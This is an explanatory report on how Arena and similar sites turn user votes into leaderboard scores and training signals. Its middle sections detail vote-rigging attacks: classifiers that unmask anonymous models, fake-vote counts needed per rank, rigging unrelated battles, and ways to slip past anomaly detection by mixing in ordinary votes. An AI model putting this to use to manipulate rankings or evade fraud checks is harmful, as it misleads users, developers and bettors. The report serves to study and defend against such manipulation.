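# Manipulation and sampling bias in crowdsourced AI preference votes

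## How user votes become scores and training signals

Crowdsourced preference votes are ordinary users' judgements of AI chatbots' answers. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply to the text a user types in (the prompt). Some prompts, such as a request for help wording an apology, have no single correct reply. Developers and researchers therefore ask people which of two replies they prefer, or whether they liked the one they got, and add up the results. They use the totals to rank models on public leaderboards and to train new models to write the kind of answer that people voted for.

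The votes come from comparison websites and chat products. On Arena, the largest comparison site, a visitor reads answers from two unnamed models in what is called a battle, then votes for one, votes for a tie, or doesn't vote. Chat products collect explicit feedback, meaning ratings that users choose to give, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the user rates a single reply instead of comparing two, and knows whose product it is.

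Arena began as Chatbot Arena, which a group of university researchers called LMSYS launched in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the site. In 2025, McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that the project was becoming a business under the name LMArena. Arena dropped the "LM", which stands for "language model", in January 2026, when the site also ranked models that make images and video. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the site's method, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By the end of June 2026, Arena claimed more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

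*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaderboard rankings affect which model people use, how much publicity a company gets, what investors decide and, ultimately, how much a developer earns.

### One battle, from prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor asks for a cover letter. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". She can keep talking to both until she is ready to vote. She then chooses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after she votes.

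Because the models are anonymous, a visitor who admires one company has no obvious way to favour it. A model's responses sometimes reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or developer. Visitors also can't choose which two models they get. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires at least one model in every battle to be available to the public and says that new or leading models can come up more often than others. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

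The site also lets people choose two named models and compare them, but those votes do not count towards the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chats with a single named model yielded no votes until March 2026, when Arena began an experiment that turns 10% of them into battles between two randomly drawn models. The leaderboard has included these votes since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Prompts in the new battles were longer, harder and more often about coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each of these two biases to its calculation.

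The next step is to turn the votes into a score for each model. A plain win rate would not do, because a model that happened to meet strong opponents would look worse than it is. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry score, a number for each model such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If the scores of A and B are a and b, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

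where e is the constant 2.718… Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and Chiang and colleagues simply set one model's score to zero.

The software calculates the scores by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice, and the best scores are those with the smallest total penalty. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because some pairs of models come up more often than others, the calculation gives more weight to votes on rarer pairs, with the aim of producing the ranking that would emerge if every pair met equally often.

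Arena then stretches the numbers to the range of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and one unit of the original score equals about 174 points. Take a model that leads another by 100 points. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the leader should win about 64% of the votes between them. A lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%.

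People often call the Arena score an Elo score, which it originally was. Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes. Most language models on the site do not change, and the site has the full record of their battles. LMSYS had also found that Elo ratings varied considerably. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores the order of votes.

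Two properties of this calculation matter to anyone who wants to tamper with it. First, the scores depend on one another. If B gains a vote against C, B's score rises, and every past win over B counts for slightly more. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that a new vote on any pair can therefore change the ranking of a model that took no part in the battle. Second, the calculation can include extra terms, such as the one for bias toward the left-hand answer. LMSYS (2024) used such terms for "style control", which adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items. With this adjustment, a model that wins because it writes more gains less from those wins.

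The last step turns scores into ranks, and the differences in score between top models are small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's ranking code, includes a worked example using votes on models from mid-2025. The first model has 1,124 points and the second has 1,098. By the formula above, that lead corresponds to a 54% win rate. Even against the tenth-place model, at 1,061, the leader would win only about 59% of votes.

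Every score also has a margin of error, and since November 2025 Arena has used these margins to show a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. In the worked example, the second-placed model has an interval from 1,082 to 1,114 points, so among the top ten models alone it could rank anywhere from second to sixth. These intervals account for random variation in a finite number of votes, but not for dishonest or unrepresentative voters.

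### From votes to training

Training on human preferences runs into a shortage of humans. A model in training writes far more trial answers than people could ever read. Developers get round this with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's past choices to predict which answer they would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. For every pair in which a person chose one answer and rejected another, the developer applies the Bradley-Terry formula again, with answers in place of models:

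P(chosen answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. A leaderboard gives each listed model one score, but a reward model can score an answer nobody has seen before, so it can be used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The chat model is therefore learning from a prediction of what people like, and it picks up the errors in that prediction.

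Battles suit this method well because each one already contains a pair. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company passes some of its visitors' feedback to model developers. Since 30 July 2026, it has also ranked models with its own reward models, built on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Thumbs votes suit the method less well because each one rates a single reply. A developer can train a model to predict the chance that a reply gets a thumbs-up, or can pair a reply that got a thumbs-up with one to the same prompt that got a thumbs-down.

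### When voters disagree

Voters judge quality by different standards, but both uses of the formula give each candidate a single number, as if all voters shared one scale and differed only by accident. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the fitted model's data, such as who is voting. In their hypothetical example, a company runs a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who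 needed to know about the grant to see how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when voters are divided in this way, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the candidates by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average win rate against all the others. In its classical form, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets points according to how many others are ranked below it.

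At the best-fitting scores, the total number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals its actual total. A higher score always means more predicted wins, and every model faces the same field of opponents. So the model with the higher average win rate must get the higher score, regardless of which opponents it beat.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. Arena weights votes to approximate even sampling, so the result should describe a leaderboard fairly well. It applies less closely to RLHF, where the candidates are all the answers a model might write. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the model changes while the data is being collected, and so do the answers it produces.

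In a small example, a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C. Sixty percent of voters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, yet B has the higher average win rate and ranks first. The Bradley-Terry scores put B about 53 Elo points above A, which implies that B wins 58% of their battles, but the true figure is 40%. More votes would not fix the error, because a single scale of scores cannot represent two incompatible orders of preference.

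B's first place can be defended, since two in five voters put A last and nobody puts B last, which arguably makes B the safer recommendation for a stranger. Voting theorists do criticize the Borda count because it can pass over a candidate who beats every other head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* applies that criticism to RLHF. A more awkward problem is that the order of A and B depends on whether C is on the list. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and ranks first, about 70 points ahead, though no voter has changed her mind about A or B. C had no chance of winning, but including it put B above A because B beat C by more than A did.

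The ranking also depends on the relative size of the two camps. If the share of voters who put A first rose from 60% to anything above two-thirds, A would overtake B with C still listed. The same visitors could make up both camps, because the basic fit doesn't take the prompt into account. If the 60% were votes on coding questions and the 40% were votes on requests for letters, a change in the mix of questions would reorder the models just as a change of voters would. An Arena score therefore depends on who votes, what they ask and which other models are listed, as well as on the model itself.

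Votes can give a distorted picture of user preferences, whether through manipulation or by accident. People can cast fraudulent votes, choose prompts that suit a favourite model, or add models to the list to shift the averages. Developers can test many private variants (unreleased versions under hidden names) and publish only the best result. Even when everyone acts in good faith, the few users who click thumbs up or down may want different things from the many who never do. Models trained on the votes also pick up these distortions.

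## Fraudulent votes: how they move a ranking, what they cost and what stops them

A vote is fraudulent if the voter casts it to move a model up or down the ranking, regardless of what she thinks of the two answers. Because the models in a battle are anonymous, she first has to work out whether either answer comes from the target model, the one whose rank she wants to change. If one does, she then votes for or against that answer.

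Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) studied both steps in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and then worked on it with Arena's developers, some of whom became co-authors. None of their experiments affected the live ranking. Like the other researchers who have measured the effect of fake votes, they added invented votes to a copy of Arena's past votes and recalculated the scores. A campaign on the real site could cost more or less than in these simulations.

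### Recognising a model by its answers

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it. Huang and colleagues put five questions such as "Who are you?" to 22 models, 1,000 times each, and searched the replies for the name of the model or its developer. "What is your model name?" worked every time on GPT-4o mini but less than half the time on Mixtral 8x7B, and none of the five questions worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When a model did answer, it usually gave only a family name such as "Llama", which several models on the list share. Asking achieves little on Arena anyway, because the site filters for model names.

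Style is a better clue. When Min and colleagues asked several models why so many books are number one best-sellers, Llama 3 8B opened with "What a great question!", while Gemma 2 9B went straight into a story about toy stores. Anyone who reads a lot of chatbot answers notices habits like these, and a very simple program can detect them too.

Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a target model's answers from little more than word counts. They collected 50 answers from every model to each prompt, with 200 prompts in each of eight categories that ranged from ordinary English chat to maths and Persian. They counted how often each word occurred in each answer, ignoring word order. For each prompt and target, they then trained a logistic regression, a basic classifier that gives each word a weight for or against the target model and adds up the weights. They trained each classifier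 on 80% of 100 answers, half of them by the target, and tested it on the rest.

On ordinary English prompts, these classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models that the paper compares in detail. Classifiers that used only the length of an answer were right 63% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models differ more on maths, code and languages other than English, and with the best prompts accuracy passed 95% for most models. Collecting the answers cost at most about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

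A developer that wanted to promote its own model could identify the model's answers by searching its own records of what the model had written, without needing a classifier. It could also train the model to leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that only the developer knows how to find.

### Many prompts for each vote

In the simulation, the manipulator asked for one battle after another, voted for the target whenever the detector picked it out, and otherwise didn't vote. Huang and colleagues assumed that the detector was right 95% of the time. They started from a record of 1.67 million votes by 477,000 users on 129 models, and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. These are some of the results:

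| Model and change of rank | Genuine votes on the model | Fake votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st down to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

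The manipulator needs far more prompts than votes because the target rarely appears. If Arena draws 129 models at equal rates, a given model appears in about one battle in 65, and the manipulator has to send a prompt in each battle to find out whether the target is there. At that rate, casting 696 votes takes about 45,000 prompts, which is much more than an afternoon's work for a few people.

Even the vote counts are probably too low. The target would appear about 698 times in 45,000 battles, almost exactly the 696 votes in the table, so the count seems to leave out battles in which the detector picked the wrong model. There would be many of these, because fewer than one in a hundred answers on the site would come from the target, compared with half in the accuracy tests. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the manipulator would cast more than 2,000 extra votes for the wrong models. Those votes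 should largely cancel out in the ranking because they would be spread across many models, but a site that limits or inspects votes would see all of them.

However, recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Raising LLaMA-13B by 50 places took 80,000 prompts with a perfect detector and 100,000 with one that was right 90% of the time. The number of prompts needed was similar whether the manipulator abstained, declared a tie or voted at random in the other battles.

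The number of votes a model already has matters much more, because they dilute the fake ones. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 votes, all against equally strong opponents whose scores stay fixed. Another 700 wins would raise its win rate to 51.7% and its score by about 12 points. With only 2,000 votes, the same 700 wins would raise its win rate to 63% and its score by about 92 points. GPT-4o, in third place with 77,509 votes, was therefore one of the hardest models to move, and pushing it down one place took 3,125 fake votes.

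The rankings of newly released models should be the easiest to move. These models have few votes, and Arena may show them more often than others, so the manipulator wastes fewer prompts waiting for them. This advantage shrinks as honest votes come in.

### Rigging battles without the target

A manipulator who votes only when the target model appears wastes 64 out of 65 battles. Min and colleagues studied how to use those other battles, which can still affect the target's rank because the models' scores depend on one another. Suppose the manipulator wants model T to overtake model R, which is one place above it. When R faces some other model, a vote against R lowers R's score and brings T closer to overtaking it. If neither T nor R is in the battle, a vote for a model that T has often beaten still helps T a little. That effect is much weaker, but using it requires no additional prompt.

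Their software identifies both models in every battle. It then calculates how each possible response (a vote for either answer, a tie or no vote) would change the gap between the target and the model just above it, and picks the best one. This calculation requires the full record of past votes. A second version uses only the public leaderboard scores and performed about as well in most tests.

For their main experiments, Min and colleagues used much the same record of 1.7 million votes on 129 models, and assumed that the manipulator always recognised the models. They chose six targets, which started at 92nd place on average. With 20,000 fake votes, rigging only the target's battles gained about 4 places, and rigging every battle gained about 10. With 50,000, the gains were about 13 and 22. When the researchers stopped the target from appearing, the first strategy could not be used, but rigging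 the remaining battles still gained 5 to 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the manipulation reduced the manipulator's gain by about one place at most.

The abstract of the same paper claims that "hundreds" of new votes are enough to improve a ranking, which is hard to reconcile with figures like 20,000. The smallest number of votes in the paper's results table is 5,000, which moved a model up about 5 places, or one place per 1,000 votes. A few hundred votes could plausibly move a model up one place where several have nearly equal scores. The claim is reasonable if it refers to such cases, but it would be badly misleading if applied to the top of the ranking.

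Min and colleagues also tried the 22 models from the earlier study, many of which ranked much higher. Twenty thousand votes raised those models by only about 2 places on average when the manipulator rigged every battle, and by about 1 place otherwise. GPT-4o mini, in fourth place, didn't move under any strategy.

The two teams also count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the manipulator takes part in, including those where the manipulator abstains, so their 20,000 votes should be compared with the 45,000 prompts in the table above, not the 696 votes. On that basis the studies roughly agree. In the other team's study, 18,000 prompts lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth, and in Min and colleagues' study, 20,000 votes did so under three of the six strategies tested.

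Perfect recognition is a generous assumption, so Min and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 25 models and a trained classifier. The classifier identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. They also tried it on answers fetched from Arena itself, using 60 prompts for each of three models, and it got between 47 and 60 right per model. In the 25-model test, rigging every battle gained the target about 5 places when the manipulator had the full record of votes and about 3 with public scores alone. Rigging only the target's battles gained about 2, even with perfect recognition of the target.

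The smaller test had only about 23,000 genuine votes to outweigh, so its gain of five places out of 25 can't be compared directly with 10 out of 129, or used to estimate how many fake votes the real leaderboard would take. It does show that a manipulator can raise a model's rank with a classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time. The target models also rose when the researchers corrected the scores for answer length, as Arena does for style. One of them, Vicuna-7B, rose further on the corrected ranking than on the ordinary one.

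### Newer models

Nearly all the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tried to identify GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 from a pool of 12 models, and found word counts less reliable. When they used word counts to identify answers to prompts from Arena's users, they were right 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude and 89% for Gemini. Their own detector raised those figures to 91%, 95% and 100% (after rounding).

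The detector is a small language model that learns to score the target's answers higher than other models' answers. It needs difficult examples, and most models' answers are too easy to tell from the target's. Cho and Kim therefore trained another small model to imitate the target, then blended its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with those it had before the training. The closer the blend is to the trained version, the more its answers resemble the target's. The detector trains on the easier imitations first, then on the harder ones.

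The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that newer models are harder to recognise by their words. The earlier study trained a new classifier for every prompt, while Cho and Kim used one detector per target for all prompts, which is harder. Their test was easier in another respect, because one of the two answers always came from the target and the detector only had to choose the likelier one. Most battles on Arena contain no answer from the target.

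Cho and Kim then simulated campaigns using about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025. Lifting OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 45,800 prompts when the manipulator voted only in o3's battles, and 22,200 when the manipulator also voted against the three models that had started at the top. For a rise from fifth to second, the same change cut the number from 16,800 to 2,000. These totals are far below the 206,000 prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably in part because there were far fewer genuine votes to outweigh. Cho and Kim warn against treating their counts as estimates of how many prompts an attack on the live site would take.

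Better recognition helped only modestly when the target model already ranked near the top. Moving o3 from fifth to first took 26,400 prompts with a detector that only counted characters, and 22,200 with either word counts or the new detector. Moving Llama 4 Scout from 45th to first took 109,100 prompts with character counts, 85,200 with word counts and 64,700 with the new detector. Making all models write in a similar style would slow a manipulator down, but perhaps not by much near the top of the list.

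### Making fake votes expensive

Arena can't see what a voter is thinking, so several of the defences aim to make fraud more expensive. Huang and colleagues write the cost of a campaign as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the detector)

where N is the number of actions, meaning prompts or votes, and m is the largest number of actions that one account can take. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the total is the $440 for the detector.

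Arena was somewhat less exposed than that. According to Huang and colleagues, it already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how often people could use the site, and a way of detecting malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

Requiring a login makes manipulation more expensive, because a manipulator has to acquire hundreds of email addresses, phone numbers or social media profiles, while an honest visitor already has one. Rate limits multiply that cost by reducing m, the number of prompts each account can send. Suppose, for illustration, that a manipulator needs to send 45,000 prompts, and that each account costs $1 and each bot check a fifth of a cent. If an account can send 100 prompts, the manipulator needs 450 accounts and pays $450 + $90 + $440 = $980. If it can send only 10, the manipulator needs 4,500 accounts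 and pays $4,500 + $90 + $440 = $5,030.

These defenses also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set its limit at, for example, the median activity of honest users, but about half of those users would then reach it. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A login page could drive casual visitors away, which might shift the ranking by changing who votes.

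Bot checks mostly add a small cost to each action rather than block it, because a manipulator can pay to get past them. The paper gives this cost formula for login, rate limits and bot checks, but does not measure how many fake votes they stop.

A rule against repeated prompts is weaker than one cost estimate suggests. Huang and colleagues estimate that if Arena ignored any prompt it had seen before, a manipulator would have to train new classifiers for every prompt, at $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. That assumes each classifier is useless for any other prompt, but later detectors work on prompts they weren't trained on. The one that Min and colleagues trained still raised its targets' ranks when they used new prompts, and the one by Cho and Kim worked almost as well without seeing the prompt at all. With a detector like that, a manipulator would have to do little more than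 write a new prompt each time.

### Spotting odd voters and unlikely votes

Arena can also look for accounts whose votes don't resemble other people's. Past votes show how often users prefer each model, so the site can work out how probable an account's choices would be if an honest user had made them. Huang and colleagues calculate

T = −2 ln(L)

where ln is the natural logarithm and L is the product of the probabilities of the account's separate choices. The more unusual the choices, the larger T becomes. The site then simulates many honest users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large. By design, that threshold also flags about 1% of honest people, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,000 users in the data.

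The test caught simulated manipulators who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles, because their votes looked like everybody else's. Huang and colleagues propose that the site publish slightly inaccurate scores. A manipulator who follows the public ranking would then copy its errors, and the site could check whether an account's votes fit the published scores better than the true ones. Adding more noise exposed more manipulators but also put more models in the wrong order, which seems a serious drawback for a leaderboard meant to rank models accurately.

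Min and colleagues ran the first of these tests on their own manipulation method. It detected the version that uses the full record of votes until the simulated manipulators mixed in some ordinary votes, which cut detection to 20% but reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. The version that relies on public scores was hard to detect even without the ordinary votes.

A cruder check temporarily ignores accounts that give the same response many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from a manipulator who abstained whenever the target was absent, even when the site waited for 100 repeats before acting. It is no use against a manipulator whose responses vary.

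All of these checks need a fair number of votes from the same account, and most accounts probably don't cast enough. Users in the first study's data cast 3.5 votes each on average, which is too few to tell a manipulator from somebody with unusual taste. A low rate limit makes manipulation more expensive by forcing the manipulator to spread votes over more accounts, but it also leaves less evidence against each account.

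The last defence filters individual votes, regardless of who cast them. In the version by Min and colleagues, the site discards a vote if the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a threshold, such as 70%. With 20,000 fake votes, rigging every battle raised the target model about 10 places without the filter and 6 or 7 with a 70% threshold. A 90% threshold had almost no effect.

Honest voters often prefer the weaker model, so this filter also discards many honest votes. If A beats B in 75% of honest votes, a 70% threshold discards the other 25%, and A then appears to win every time. The filter also fails to stop fraud among the top-ranked models, where fraud would bring the most benefit. In the worked example from Arena's ranking code, the leader would beat the tenth-placed model only about 59% of the time, so a 70% threshold would remove no votes between models in the top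 ten.

Someone with enough money could avoid all these checks by hiring real people to vote. Huang and colleagues concede that stopping such a manipulator would be almost impossible, and claim only that the defences make fraud significantly more expensive. The defences probably deter someone running a script for fun, but are less likely to deter a company that expects a higher rank to bring in millions.

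### Who would do it, and whether anyone has

Developers have a commercial motive to manipulate rankings, but gamblers have a more direct one. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets, let people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, and both have offered contracts on which company has the best AI model. In August 2025, Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put that month's trading in AI markets at around $20 million and described a day trader who follows Arena's leaderboard, X and Discord.

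Some of these contracts pay out according to Arena's ranking. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* gives the rules for one from 2025. The winner was the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern Time that day, with style control turned off, and a tie went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. Someone trying to rig the result would have needed to hold first place only at that moment. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* describes an even looser contract. It pays if any model reaches a stated score by the end of 2026, so a manipulator could choose whichever model was closest to that score.

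Traders can also profit without waiting for the result. The day trader in the Hindustan Times article noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site in GPT-5's favour. He bought contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold them at 87 cents once others agreed with him. He did nothing improper, but a temporary change in the ranking might move prices similarly.

The sums traded vary widely. On the Meta contract, 502 people traded $135,000. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* shows only about $850 to $4,000 for each of four outcomes in a market on the top model for 20 June 2026. That market also settled on Arena's leaderboard. Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* lists $1.88 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026.

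Trading volume overstates what a manipulator could win, because it counts every resale and because heavy buying drives up the price. Most of these markets look too small to justify a serious campaign. The exception would be a large market on a close race, where a few thousand dollars' worth of fake votes might decide the outcome.

People have tried to profit from events they could influence. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reported that market operators had caught several insider traders that year, including a former congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. None of the cases it described involved AI rankings.

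Arena said in January 2025, in a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Searches since then have found no documented case. This is only mildly reassuring, because the manipulators who best imitated honest voters would be the least likely to get caught.

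## How few votes decide who ranks first

Deleting a few votes can change which model ranks first, even when every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had to delete only two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models to put a different model first.

### Finding the votes that matter

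There are more than 10^194 ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, so the researchers, who work at MIT and IBM, couldn't try every deletion. They instead estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores.

They first fit the Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then calculate how those scores would shift if one vote counted for slightly less. For a vote between A and B, the shift depends on

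y − p

where y is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and p is A's chance of winning according to the fitted scores. Suppose A leads B by 400 points, which makes p about 0.91. If A wins, y − p is 0.09 and the vote hardly matters. If A loses, it is −0.91, so an upset has ten times the influence of the expected result. The shift is smaller if the two models have already fought many battles.

Starting with the closest pairs of models, the researchers pick out the votes that do most to keep each pair in its current order. They delete those votes and fit the scores again to check that the order has changed. Every count they report has passed that check, but a smaller set of votes might also work, because the method can miss a group of votes that matter a great deal together when none stands out alone.

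| Data | Votes | Deleted to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Arena, AI judge instead of users | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
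| MT-bench, expert raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Lower places on the text leaderboard were just as easy to change. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one vote changed the top ten.

MT-bench's ranking held up better than the others. It compares six models on 80 questions that its designers wrote to test skills such as maths and reasoning, and its 58 human raters were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the designed questions and expert raters explain the result. The raters can't be the whole explanation, since the leader was also fairly secure when an AI judge replaced them. Part of the difference in percentages comes from the number of models. With six models, each takes part in a third of all comparisons on average, while with 64 each takes part in 3%, so most Arena votes don't involve the leaders. That could account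 for a tenfold difference, but the actual difference is nearly 800-fold.

Most of the rest probably comes from how close the top two models were. In the first version of the study, which left out ties, the MT-bench leader won 63% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up, compared with 55% on Arena. When the researchers deleted every Arena battle involving the runner-up, the leader was further ahead of its nearest rival, and changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2. With the second- to fifth-placed models all removed, it took 63 votes, still only 0.1% of the total.

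When a race is close, removing a few results can change who ranks first, even if the results don't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers applied the same test to 109,892 NBA games, and deleting 17 of them changed the top team.

### The two votes

GPT-4-0125-preview, one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top of the list, lost both of the votes that decided first place on Arena. In one battle, a user asked how to write Python code that other people could install. GPT-4 gave a full guide with working examples, while Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, gave a short, unfinished outline. The user voted for Vicuna. In the other, a student wanted creative C++ projects to put on a CV, and GPT-4 suggested things like a memory allocator and a compiler. The student voted for StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th place, which suggested projects such as chatbots and shopping recommendations, few of which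 had much to do with C++.

The researchers showed both pairs of answers to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters might have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The student might also have preferred the idea of building a chatbot to building a memory allocator.

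The paper is inconsistent about which model originally ranked first, but deleting two of GPT-4-0125-preview's losses can only have helped it, so it must have risen from second place to first. In the first version, that model started in first place, and deleting nine votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. Counting ties therefore seems to have been enough to swap the top two models.

A rough calculation shows how close the scores were. The average model in these data had about 1,800 battles. If a model with that many battles typically has a 70% chance of winning, deleting a loss in a battle it was 90% likely to win raises its score by about 0.4 points. Two such deletions add less than one point, and a model that leads another by one point is expected to beat it 50.1% of the time.

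Deleting two other losses to equally weak models would have had the same effect, because the gap was so small and the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use the content of the prompts and answers. The method also tends to select upsets, which are the votes most likely to look like mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how many of Arena's votes are mistakes.

### Careless voters and honest disagreement

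Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) had already tested how careless voting could change rankings based on the same Arena data in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They assumed that the recorded votes were correct, replaced some of them with random votes and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st. With 1%, only Mistral 7B moved of the three, by two places.

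The 10% is an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate how many Arena users vote carelessly. It amounts to about 5,700 votes, which is a lot for a change of five places in the middle of the table. Random votes favour no model, so they mostly pull the scores closer together without changing their order. Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks more like luck among closely ranked models than a steady effect. When the researchers cast the same 10% of votes deliberately for one model at a time, each of the three models rose at least four places.

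A site can't easily find careless voters by looking for people who disagree with everyone else, because careful voters disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged specific qualities, including reasoning and writing style. The researchers measured the students' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value was 0.27, and several were below zero.

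Zhao and colleagues don't think a site should throw such votes away. An even split between two answers suggests that the models are about equally good at that kind of question. But when most votes are on such questions, they outweigh the votes on questions where the models differ.

### Fragile, steerable or uncertain

An outsider may not be able to control a ranking even if deleting a few votes would overturn it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) measured fragility, steering and uncertainty separately. They estimated each vote's influence in much the same way, but also tried reversing votes and adding new ones.

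The researchers looked for the fewest vote changes that would produce a new leader. On the Arena data, it took deleting 5 votes, reversing 3 or adding 9. Adding votes worked even when they chose only which models to pair and the higher-scoring model always won, so when the top scores are this close, the choice of battles can decide the leader.

The newer study counted 5 deletions where the earlier study counted 2, so these numbers depend on the search method and perhaps on how ties are treated. The gap is much wider on WebDev Arena, where the newer study needed 179 deletions and the earlier one 18. Yet the newer study changed the leader there with only 12 reversals. Reversing a vote between evenly matched models has about the same effect as deleting two votes, so the 179 probably comes from a poor search.

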